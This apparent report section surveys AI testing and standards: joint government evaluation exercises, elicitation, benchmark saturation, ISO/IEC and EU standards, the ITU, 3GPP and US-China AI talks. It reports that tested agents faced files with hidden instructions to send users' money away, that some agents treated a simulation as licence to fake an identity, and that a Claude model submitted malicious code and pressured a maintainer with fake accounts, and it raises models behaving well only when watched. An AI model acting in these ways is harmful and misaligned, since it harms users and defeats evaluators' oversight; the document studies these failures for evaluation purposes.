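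The judge would also have to decide when developers could resume, and a loss figure can't help with that. Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe, or will find out soon. If developers adopted a limit without agreeing on a test for resuming, the judge would have to keep them waiting indefinitely or let them resume based on a guess.

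## Joint government tests of AI models

Since 2024, government institutes from nine countries and the European Union have been trying out common tests for AI models. These joint exercises are the nearest AI counterpart to the shared conformance testing of phones, but they don't certify anything. The institutes mainly want to learn how to test, and they did not name the models in their largest exercise.

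### A network without China

The institutes formed their network in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members, listed in UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. (UK AISI is Britain's AI Security Institute.)

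In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the network's name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government, which now coordinates the network, attributed the change to "evolving priorities". Britain and the United States had already removed the word from their own institutes' names. The American one is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which promised in February 2026 to keep advocating for both American interests and rigorous measurement in the network (CAISI, 2026). The narrower focus has a practical advantage, since governments can agree on how to measure an ability without agreeing on how much of it is too dangerous.

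China is not a member of the network, whereas its standards organisation is one of the seven partners in 3GPP. Chinese institutions set up a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in February 2025. There is some contact at conferences. GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026) lists Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, among the supporters of a safety research meeting in Singapore. But the network has tested models in Mandarin without a Chinese institute taking part, and Chinese developers may be reluctant to accept tests that their country did not help write.

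### The first two exercises

In November 2024, the United States, Britain and Singapore led a pilot test of one model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* calls the pilot a "proof-of-concept". It covered the model's general academic knowledge, its command of several languages, and whether it invented facts that were not in a text it had been given.

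The second exercise, in early 2025, tested whether models that seem safe in English are also safe in other languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes how Singapore tested two openly available models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages, including English, French, Telugu and Kiswahili. A third model graded the answers, and the institutes compared its grades with those of human graders.

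The United States is not among the nine participants listed for this exercise or the next one, but its institute wrote the version of one cybersecurity test that the others used in the third exercise.

### Fraud, leaks and disagreeing graders

The third exercise, in mid-2025, was the largest. It tested *agents*, which are models that use tools and carry out tasks over many steps. Singapore led the half on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the half on cybersecurity. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on both halves.

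For the first half, the institutes gave two agents simulated tools and 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as retrieving another person's chat history. Others were harmless requests with a trap, such as a file containing hidden instructions to send the user's money to a stranger, or a list of posts to publish, one of which included a password.

Model A, the larger of the two, passed 33% to 57% of the tasks, depending on the language. Model B passed 14% to 35%. These figures reflect both safety and competence, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or could not use the tools. In English, the agents failed to complete about 30% of the harmless tasks.

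Incompetence can also make a model look safer. Model B scored 8 percentage points higher on handling sensitive information in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team suspected that the model couldn't follow the hidden Farsi instructions well enough to do harm. The team expected models to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improved.

Two other models graded the results alongside human annotators. The better grader disagreed with the humans on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. The average pass rates of the two agents were 23 points apart, so the choice of grader could matter as much as the choice of agent. Both graders tended to be too lenient. One task required an agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and the graders classed this as harmless. They also sometimes passed agents that began a malicious task and then paused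 to ask a question.

People also disagreed with each other, for example over whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. The Canadian and French teams give different English pass rates for Model A in the same report, 57.1% and 60%.

### Which settings changed the score

In the cybersecurity half, Britain, Australia and the European Union tested two other models, E and F, on two public sets of hacking puzzles. Intercode has 79 puzzles and Cybench has 40, which are much harder. The models had ten attempts at each. The testers then changed one setting at a time:

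| Change | Effect on success |
|---|---|
| Different puzzle set | By far the largest. With the ordinary instructions, Model E solved 67.5% of Intercode and 10.5% of Cybench |
| Instructions to reason step by step, or with a worked example | Not significant |
| Removing either the Python tool or the command-line tools | Not significant |
| More randomness in the model's output (a higher "temperature") | Worse for Model E, little change for Model F |
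| Doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens | Almost none |

Seah and colleagues had expected more of these settings to affect the results. When the testers removed a tool, the models usually found a workaround, such as running Python through the command line. They still succeeded about as often, but with more effort. Without the Python tool, Model F used 120 times as many tokens on Intercode.

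Model F had additional settings that limited its randomness and Model E did not, which probably explains why temperature hurt only Model E's performance. A laboratory trying to reproduce the test could get a different result if it copied the temperature but not those settings. The report's closing recommendations mistakenly name Model F as the temperature-sensitive model.

Some failures were the testers' fault. The instructions for one Intercode puzzle called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", which caused an agent to fail four of its ten attempts. Another puzzle required a download that the test environment blocked, so both models failed it every time. Faults of this kind appeared in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. 3GPP approves a test only after a real device has passed it. A similar rule would probably have exposed the blocked download, but it might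 have missed the misnamed file, because a model could still solve that puzzle.

More recent work has been smaller or less experimental. Singapore AISI and its South Korean counterpart tested agents on 12 everyday office and customer-service tasks, and found that an agent could complete a task correctly and still mishandle data. In July 2026 the network met in Seoul and completed its first best-practice guidance, which covers choosing benchmarks, keeping results comparable, drawing out a model's abilities and logging. UK AISI presents it as advice for third-party evaluators, and the members plan to cover agents in more depth next.

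### How hard the tester tries

A phone under test transmits at full power when the simulator sends the command. Testers have no such command for an AI model, so they have to work to bring out its best performance, a process they call *elicitation*. They may rewrite the instructions, supply better tools or allow more time. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers gave up too soon.

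In the third exercise, both models gained little from having more than about a million tokens. But in the 32-step network attack described earlier, newer models' success was still rising as the allowance grew towards 100 million tokens, 40 times the joint exercise's usual limit. If a standard had fixed its allowance by the 2025 results, testers would have underestimated the models of 2026. Seah and colleagues foresaw this, and advised testers to check before each new evaluation where extra tokens stop helping.

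The software around a model also matters. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a forum post, argues that much of the practical improvement in AI programming during 2025 came from products such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which give a model tools and organise its work. It criticises METR for testing models without such products. A fixed set of tools makes scores comparable, as a phone simulator does, but a criminal will use whatever tools work best. A safety test probably needs both a standardised run and one in which testers do all they can to get the best performance from the model.

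### Leaked questions and outgrown tests

A model can score well from memory if its training data includes the test questions. This can happen by accident, because developers collect much of their data from the web and many benchmarks are public. OpenAI concluded in February 2026 that SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test, had lost its value, partly because models had seen some of its problems in training (Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, September 2026, recounts the decision). The joint exercises also drew mostly on public benchmarks, so they had little protection against this problem.

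Canada's institute recommended in July 2026 that evaluators explain their purpose and methods openly but withhold sensitive test data, such as questions about weapons. Withholding the data, however, would mean fewer people could notice a misnamed file.

A *saturated* test can no longer distinguish between strong models. Saturation has made METR's best-known measure, the *time horizon*, less precise. METR estimates how long each task in its collection takes a human expert, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If a capability tier had begun at 24 hours, nobody could have said whether the model was in it. The collection had few very long tasks, and METR had often guessed how long people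 would need for them.

Companies also have trouble testing their models. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it was less confident than before that AI had not yet doubled the speed of the company's research, because its most concrete tests had begun to "saturate" (Benzinga, 2026).

Kinniment and colleagues updated METR's measurements in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that METR added much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Tasks like these let the scale measure somewhat more capable models, but a computer can't mark them, so the result depends on the marker's opinion.

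Time horizons may be an uneven scale for AI ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Moving from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Tiers set at equal multiples of time horizon would not be evenly spaced by ability.

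### Models that notice the test

In the third joint exercise, some agents realised their surroundings were simulated. One created a false identity and applied for an American social security number, while advising the user to use "such simulations responsibly and ethically". In English, annotators found at least two such cases for Model A and five for Model B. These agents mostly took the simulation as permission to go ahead. A more capable model might instead behave well only while it believed someone was checking.

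During a UK AISI test in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute later replayed the scenario. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that newer Claude models attacked less and more often said they were being tested. The attack rate alone can't show whether Anthropic made its models safer or the models became better at spotting a test.

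Testers can make the simulation more convincing, and Seah and colleagues recommend imitating popular tools down to their search syntax. Testers can also check a model's reasoning for remarks that it may be in a test, as long as models continue to write such remarks.

### What outsiders are allowed to publish

Anyone could download most of the models used in the joint exercises, so access was largely not a problem. Frontier developers keep their strongest models private for a time, and outsiders need the company's consent to evaluate them. METR has had more access than most outside evaluators. For a report published in the first half of 2026, it examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to its *Progress Report* (2026).

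In a later, deeper assessment of Anthropic, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, although Anthropic let them use its models for the work free of charge. They also saw data on training compute, the scores of unreleased models and forecasts for a future model.

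METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. The best public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives a factor of 1.9. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores give factors from 1.1 to 2.9.

Readers cannot narrow that range because Anthropic redacted most of the strongest evidence. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they covered. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks METR is implying that the full case is stronger than the public one. He would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the report at all, and suggests that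 Congress ask to see the rest.

Anyone who wants AI development to slow down has reason to welcome redactions that keep competitors from speeding up, but secrecy also leaves the public dependent on the company's choice of words. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that the speed-up from AI was "not yet" a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in the private version Anthropic called it plausible that it had exceeded that factor. METR was the outside reader who could compare the two versions. METR (2026) had already judged that the evidence in Anthropic's previous risk report, including a small staff survey, did not adequately support the conclusion.

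More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter in September 2026 on the terms such evaluators should have. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks companies to admit several independent organisations, give them full editorial control and never make payment depend on the findings. Anthropic's right to redact is in tension with full editorial control, although METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk.

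### Would better procedure be enough?

Telecom laboratories also face random variation, error and manufacturers who want their products to pass. They handle these problems with repeated measurements, agreed methods and accreditation. AI testers could adopt much of this approach.

Repeated trials are the easiest to adopt. In the third exercise, Model E solved 49% of the Intercode puzzles on some attempts but not others, and Model F did so on 57%. A single run would therefore have shown very little about a model's ability to solve any one puzzle. Uncertainty about the overall success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so testers need not run many. But repetition only reduces the effect of chance. A model that recognises a test, or can't download the file it needs, may fail in the same way every time.

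*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Frase et al., 2025) describes a safety benchmark of the same name from the industry consortium MLCommons, which tests AI systems on a large set of hidden questions. The benchmark covers 12 kinds of hazard, from violent crime to bad medical advice, and gives each system one of five grades, from "Poor" to "Excellent". Developers can practise on one set of 12,000 prompts, but MLCommons grades their systems on another 12,000 that it keeps secret. Automated graders judge the answers by a published standard.

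This is much closer to phone certification than the joint exercises are, and it shows that competing companies can accept one hidden test and one scale. The grading is still a weak point. The top grade requires unsafe answers to fewer than 0.1% of prompts, or fewer than 12 in 12,000, but a grader that wrongly flagged 1% of safe answers would flag about 120 safe answers as unsafe. Ghosh and colleagues list uncertainty in the grading as a limitation, along with the single question-and-answer format, which leaves out agents.

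AILuminate also measures something easier to test than a capability tier. It checks whether a system declines to give harmful answers, and developers want to do well on that, as phone makers do on their tests. A capability-tier test would have to measure the most a model could do for a determined attacker. Developers may prefer a low score on such a test, and keeping the questions secret doesn't help if the model performs below its ability.

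Accreditation could make testers' work more consistent. GovInsider reports that Singapore plans to certify private AI testing firms. Phone laboratories are similarly accredited under ISO 17025. Certification might have prevented some of the mistakes in the joint exercises, such as blocked downloads and unclear rules for graders. It would help less with access, since METR's evidence was kept out of the published report for reasons other than competence. Testers would also need a right to see the model and the data, and either permission to publish or a regulator entitled to read evidence withheld from the public.

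## AI at the formal standards bodies

An accredited laboratory needs a document to test against, and nobody has yet written one for the most capable AI models, as 3GPP has for phones. Established standards bodies have been working on AI since 2017, when ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) set up a joint committee called SC 42. It has published standards on subjects including vocabulary, risk management and bias, but none sets limits on a model's capabilities.

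### A certificate for the company

Roberts and Ziosi, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (2025), count 45 participating countries and 25 observers in SC 42. The United States and China both take part. The committee's best-known standard is ISO/IEC 42001, from December 2023. It is a *management standard*, which covers how an organisation works rather than what it sells. 3GPP's limits on a phone's transmit power are an example of a *product standard*.

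To comply with ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation has to write a policy on AI and name the people responsible for it. It must assess the risks of its AI systems and their possible effects on people and society, then decide what to do about them. It also has to keep records, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. An annex lists 38 controls, such as recording where training data came from, and the organisation may leave out any of them if it explains why. Outside auditors can then certify the organisation.

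Suppose a developer's rules require staff to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons, and a senior committee to approve each release. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would check that staff ran the tests and that the committee met and recorded its reasons. The standard doesn't specify how hard the tests must be or how much ability is too much, so two certified companies could test the same model and reach opposite decisions about releasing it. Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025. Thirteen months later it dropped the cyber category from its scaling policy, and the standard has no cyber threshold that would have prevented this.

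A management certificate suits AI in one respect, because it covers the organisation and so would last longer than a certificate for a model. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees pointed out that developers change their models constantly, so a model's certificate could soon lose its value. NESAS, the telecom security scheme, checks both the manufacturer and the product.

### Europe's late standards

European law gives AI standards a larger role. In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, to write standards supporting the AI Act by the end of April 2025. Their joint AI committee, JTC 21, missed that date. Smith's *What happened* lists several causes, including the complexity of the work and limited resources. The committee also had to find consensus among one of the largest and most varied memberships of any European standards committee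 in memory, and parts of the AI Act had no equivalent in existing international work.

The Commission issued a further request in 2025. The set of standards is complicated enough that JTC 21 has also been preparing a guide to how they relate to each other and to the law. StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* describes this guide.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC shortened their procedure for AI standards. Normally their national members comment and vote on a draft at a stage called the Enquiry, the committee revises it, and the members then hold a formal vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that if members approve a draft at the Enquiry, it can skip the formal vote, and the committee deals with their comments in the next version. CEN and CENELEC call the measure exceptional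 and temporary. It saves time, but a standard can be published with faults that members have already pointed out.

JTC 21's quality management standard, EN 18286, was among the first to reach the Enquiry. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, it was adopted on 12 July 2026, more than three years after the Commission's original request, and took effect on 14 October.

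Adoption alone gives a standard no special legal force. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission first reviews whether a standard accurately reflects the law. If it does, the Commission lists it in the EU's Official Journal, and a company that follows the standard is then presumed to meet the corresponding legal duties.

The delay also affected the law. In November 2025 the Commission proposed later fallback dates for the rules on high-risk AI systems, as FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Act August 2026 Deadline at Risk as Standards Development Delays* reports. A legislature that relies on a standards committee for the details may have to postpone its rules until the committee finishes.

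Even if they had arrived on time, these standards would have done little to create capability tiers. The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025) presents them as a way for companies to comply with the rules for high-risk systems. That category depends mostly on how people use the AI, for example to screen job applicants. The AI Act sets separate rules for general-purpose models, however capable they are.

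### A code of practice instead

Those separate duties took effect in August 2025, before any standard was ready. The AI Act lets developers use a code of practice to show compliance until a European standard exists. Independent experts appointed by the Commission's AI Office wrote the code, revising it over several drafts with comments from about a thousand participants. They finished in July 2025, roughly ten months after starting and two months late. The Commission later endorsed the code.

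The code's safety and security chapter is for developers of models that pose systemic risk, which the law presumes of models above its compute threshold. The chapter comes closer to capability tiers than anything from SC 42 or JTC 21. For each major risk, a developer must define measurable tiers based largely on what a model can do, including at least one that its model has not reached, and explain what safeguards each tier requires. But each developer chooses where its tiers begin, so the code makes companies' own frameworks more systematic without requiring their tiers to start at the same level.

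The experts worked faster than JTC 21 partly because they could settle the wording themselves after listening to everyone. The drawback is that companies don't have to sign. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the AI Act and show in some other way that it does.

### The ITU in Doha

The ITU's *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/information and communication technologies* (2022), known as Resolution 214, directs the organisation to continue its work on AI related to telecommunications and to help build networks on which others can deploy AI. It leaves broader AI standards to other organisations and mentions the parent committee of SC 42 as one body working on them.

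ITU staff describe the organisation's role more broadly. In 2024, Australia, Canada and the United States proposed a resolution on AI standards "in support of telecommunications" (ITU, 2024). Members adopted Resolution 101 in New Delhi that year, and ITU now cites it as emphasising ITU's recognised role in "establishing trusted AI standards". ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026) lists "Standards and Policy" as one of three pillars of its AI work, alongside practical solutions and training.

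Governments had a chance to change this mandate at the Plenipotentiary Conference, the ITU's highest decision-making body, which met in Doha from 9 to 27 November 2026. They submitted six proposals to amend Resolution 214. Anthony Rutkowski, a critic of the American proposal, writes in CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution* that it would have replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in the text, removed references to shared concerns, and barred the ITU from work supporting AI governance, regulation or ethics. He calls the other five modest. They came from African states, Arab states, European administrations, Australia, and a group of China, India and Vietnam.

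The European Union also wanted limits, though milder ones. It argued in the Council of the EU's *EU-holdninger, der skal indtages med henblik på ITU's plenipotentiærkonference 2026* (2026) that the ITU should keep to its mandate and avoid duplicating other organisations' work. Within that mandate, the EU supported cooperation with other UN agencies on beneficial uses of AI.

The conference ended in consensus. *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) reports that governments agreed to promote secure and interoperable use of AI, help developing countries build AI skills, and support international AI standards and best practices that make communications technology more efficient and resilient. None of the announced priorities concerns measuring or limiting frontier models.

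CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reports that 179 of the ITU's 194 member states attended the conference and 158 of those signed the final documents. The ITU initially restricted the provisional text to authorised users, so outsiders couldn't tell how much of the American proposal it contained. Regardless, an attempt to set capability tiers through the ITU would face opposition from the United States, where most of the leading developers are based.

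### 3GPP leaves the models alone

3GPP's specifications increasingly cover AI, but only its use in mobile networks. There were "no plans in sight" to specify AI models themselves, according to 3GPP's (2025) account of a February 2025 talk by Juan Montojo of Qualcomm. Manufacturers and operators already use such models and can keep designing their own. 3GPP specifies how equipment collects data for the models, delivers them to phones, monitors their performance and switches them on or off.

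A phone might use a small model to predict which of a mast's radio beams will give it the best signal. 3GPP needs the network to be able to detect poor predictions and tell the phone to return to the ordinary method, but it doesn't need to know how the model works. 3GPP has assumed that developers finish training a model before deploying it in a network, although Montojo expected some training to happen during use starting with 6G.

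AI governance could adopt this division by setting a common rule for monitoring and shutdown and leaving the design to the developer. The division is much easier to apply to a beam predictor than to a general-purpose model, because the network can soon check whether the prediction was right and the phone can fall back on a conventional method. A general-purpose model has no single measure of success, and a dangerous ability may not show up in ordinary use.

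Operators also pushed for principles on AI data, including user consent and operator control over what phones collect. 3GPP compares some of these to the principles of the EU's AI Act. The operators' principles protect them and their customers, and have nothing to do with how capable a model is. AI will be part of the Release 21 specifications from the start, so 3GPP's involvement will grow, but in this same limited role.

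### Fifty interviews

Roberts and Ziosi investigated whether formal bodies could do more. They interviewed 50 people who write AI standards, work for competing organisations, or use standards in government and business. Including users mattered because people who write standards tend to favour writing more. One interviewee said that to some standards writers, "everything looks like a nail that needs to be hammered by the ISO".

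Most of the interviews concerned one example, standards for reducing unfair bias in large language models. Interviewees generally agreed that formal bodies could help, and credited the main ones with good reputations, sound procedures, wide international representation and a record of influential standards. They also described four weaknesses.

**Few companies use the standards, apart from ISO/IEC 42001.** Industry groups and government institutes publish their own guidance and tests, often faster and with more help from AI developers, and interviewees felt overwhelmed by the number of options. AI customers also put less pressure on developers to adopt standards than phone operators put on their suppliers, because AI developers sell to almost every industry and no small group of buyers has comparable power.

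**Some disputes over AI standards are about values.** Under an American rule of thumb, hiring is suspect if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the most successful group's, so a company that interviews 50% of male applicants should interview at least 40% of female applicants. One interviewee said that a standard following this rule would be illegal to use in Britain. SC 42 has avoided some of these disputes by treating bias as a special case of inaccuracy, but that doesn't settle what is fair.

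Participation is uneven. One interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Another said that well-paid industry representatives spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five. Delegations from poorer countries are smaller and often abstain. ISO and IEC give each country one vote, but a multinational can influence several votes by placing experts on several national committees. 3GPP lets companies vote directly but caps the votes of each corporate group. The European Ombudsman has handled a complaint from an organisation that had questioned the Commission about the mix of experts in JTC 21 and the transparency of CEN and CENELEC.

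OpenAI and several other AI developers were largely absent from the formal standards bodies. Roberts and Ziosi argue that this is because AI products, unlike the internet, don't need a shared standard to function.

**The process is slow.** An ISO standard takes 18, 24 or 36 months to develop. If the computation needed for a given ability fell sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, it would fall about 15-fold in 18 months and 216-fold in 36. A tier defined by compute could therefore be badly out of date when the standard is published. Formal bodies have faster procedures, including one for adopting an outside group's text. Roberts and Ziosi warn that these are still slow for AI and allow less scrutiny of corporate proposals. Wider participation can slow the process further, because newcomers reopen questions that others had nearly settled.

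Fairness is an imperfect guide to how formal bodies would handle capability tiers. Whether a model can complete a network attack is a more technical question than whether it is fair, so these bodies might agree on a test more easily. They would still have to make a value judgment about how much danger to accept. Slow standard-setting may be a bigger problem for capability tests than for fairness, which researchers had studied for years before language models complicated it.

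### Settled questions and new ones

Roberts and Ziosi consider three responses, including speeding up the formal bodies and replacing them with newer organisations. Replacement happened with the internet, where the Internet Engineering Task Force succeeded after ISO's attempt had failed. But the internet needed what Cihon calls network standards, whereas rules about harm to other people need outside pressure. Formal bodies can help create that pressure through their links to governments and certifiers. Making these bodies much faster could weaken the consensus that makes their standards credible.

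Their preferred answer is to divide the work. Formal bodies would standardise settled, "trailing-edge" matters, mainly procedures and management, while faster organisations would write the detailed specifications for "leading-edge" matters such as testing the newest models. A shipping container can be built and tested from a standard that gives its dimensions and performance requirements, but an AI standard also needs more detailed specifications beneath it, which someone has to keep up to date.

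The main argument for keeping formal bodies involved is their legal and political standing. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade requires governments to base their technical regulations on international standards where these exist, and ISO, IEC and the ITU are the leading bodies that write them. A test agreed among a few AI companies would have a much weaker claim to be an international standard. Governments can also cite formal standards in their own laws, and countries with no frontier developer can vote on those standards.

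Trade law puts only limited pressure on governments to follow international AI standards. Under the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, governments may depart from an international standard that would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim, such as national security. The agreement also applies only to goods, and a model that customers use over the internet may count as a service.

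### Bringing in the institutes

Government AI institutes are good candidates for the faster work because they employ technical specialists and already test frontier models. A formal standard could require developers to have a competent tester check each model for dangerous cyber abilities before release, and to keep the results. An institute would supply the tests and revise them as models improved.

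MLCommons, which runs the AILuminate benchmark, and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, already have formal liaisons with SC 42. Roberts and Ziosi found that the institutes' links with formal bodies appeared weak. In the United States, CAISI has one route to those bodies because it belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST has been preparing "zero drafts", early texts that it develops with outside comments and can offer to formal bodies as a starting point.

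Dividing the work would also divide control over the tiers. If a standard refers to a particular edition of a test suite, the standards body's members know what they have approved, but the tests will become outdated. If it refers to the latest edition, the institute can make a tier stricter or looser without another vote. 3GPP largely avoids this problem because the same partnership writes both the specifications for phones and the tests.

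*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) proposes that the institutes work in three overlapping groups. The first would contain the countries that signed the Seoul Declaration on AI safety, the second would add China, and the third would be open to every country. The institutes' present network is closest to the first, so if an SC 42 standard relied on the network's tests, China would be voting on tests it had not helped write.

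## Talks between governments on frontier AI

China is outside the institutes' testing network, but in 2026 it began discussing AI safety directly with the United States. The two governments have agreed to hold a dialogue and set up a channel to warn each other about AI incidents. An American official says their presidents also agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. The two governments have not announced any shared capability threshold, test or limit.

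### From Beijing to Shenzhen

The Biden administration held one round of AI talks with China in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Months into Trump's second term, the new administration had not indicated whether it would continue the talks, according to *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025).

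The current dialogue began with Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. Lawder's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected a protocol to keep criminals and other "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the strongest models. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that Beijing announced the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, while Washington did not at first issue a matching statement.

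On 20 September, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Sedensky (2026) reports in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* that China's state news agency mentioned only issues "relating to AI". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the officials kept chip export controls out of the talks and that Beijing had not said by the next day whether it accepted the proposal.

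China accepted a channel within the week, after Xi and Trump met at the White House on 24 September. The two governments issued separate statements. The American statement, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a channel for incidents and a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with another exchange by November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports the same two items in China's statement, which was one page long and gave little detail.

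Bessent described more ambitious plans on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would bring the dialogue closer to the testing institutes' work, but it would not commit either country to use the other's tests.

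Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC about their understanding on military AI. His wording, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), leaves the scope of that understanding unclear. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, then that it should not be autonomous for "major military actions". A system that chose a small drone's targets on its own might violate the first version but not the second.

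The official Chinese account, carried by Xiong (2026) in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, does not list that agreement and mentions neither the incident channel nor the testing of models. It reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control. More than a week later, Udinmwen reported that neither government had explained how the military understanding would work.

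| Date in 2026 | Who met | What they announced on AI | Published text |
|---|---|---|---|
| May, Beijing | Trump and Xi | A dialogue between governments | Chinese announcement; no matching American one at first |
| 20 September, New York | Bessent and He | An American proposal for incident notices | None agreed; Bessent described it to reporters |
| 24 September, Washington | Trump and Xi | A dialogue and an incident channel | Separate American and Chinese statements |
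| 19 November, Shenzhen | Trump and Xi | Human involvement in major military decisions, according to Bessent | Separate accounts that differ |

The leaders published a joint text in Shenzhen with President Putin of Russia. Its four points cover UN reform, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear weapons, but not AI (Xinhua, *Full text*, 2026).

### What would count as an incident?

An incident channel needs a rule for when to use it. The public descriptions refer to incidents that are "serious" or could affect national security, but they don't define either term. They also give no deadline for sending a notice, unlike the incident-reporting rules in California's and New York's AI laws.

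Suppose an American company's AI agent broke into a software platform that Chinese firms also used. The company might consider the matter closed once it had repaired the damage, while Chinese officials might want to know within hours whether the agent had copied itself elsewhere. To settle such cases in advance, the two governments would need to agree on how much damage or loss of control requires notice. That would be a kind of shared threshold, though for events rather than models.

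They would also need a common vocabulary, but so far they do not even share a name for the technology. Trump prefers "super intelligence", and the White House said in September that Xi had agreed to use it. Two months later, the Chinese account quoted above used "super intelligence" in reporting Trump's remarks and "artificial intelligence" in reporting Xi's. The choice of term could matter if officials took it literally, because a model can cause a serious incident without being superintelligent.

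### Who should set the rules

Other countries have little say in a bilateral dialogue. The UN Security Council discussed AI on 23 September 2026, the day before the White House summit, and speakers differed over who should set the rules.

China wants a larger role for international bodies. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. China's action plan, published at the same time, supported standards work through the ITU, ISO and IEC. The proposed organisation would give developing countries a forum, which the institutes' network does not, and would give China influence as host. The plan did not propose capability tiers or a ceiling on training.

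The United States has resisted this approach. At a Security Council debate in September 2025, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control" over AI. The American proposal to restrict the ITU's work on AI followed the same policy. The United States has been willing to discuss incidents with China, but it has opposed the kind of institution in which the two might negotiate common capability levels with other countries.

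### Turning a goal into a checkable claim

If the two governments wanted a limit, each would need to know whether the other was keeping it. Vice President Vance gave this as a reason for doubt when asked about pausing dangerous AI development, questioning whether China would pause too (quoted in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, 2026).

Five days after the Shenzhen meeting, the non-profit Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). The paper, by a group of Chinese and Western researchers, examines how governments could turn broad goals into concrete claims that someone can check.

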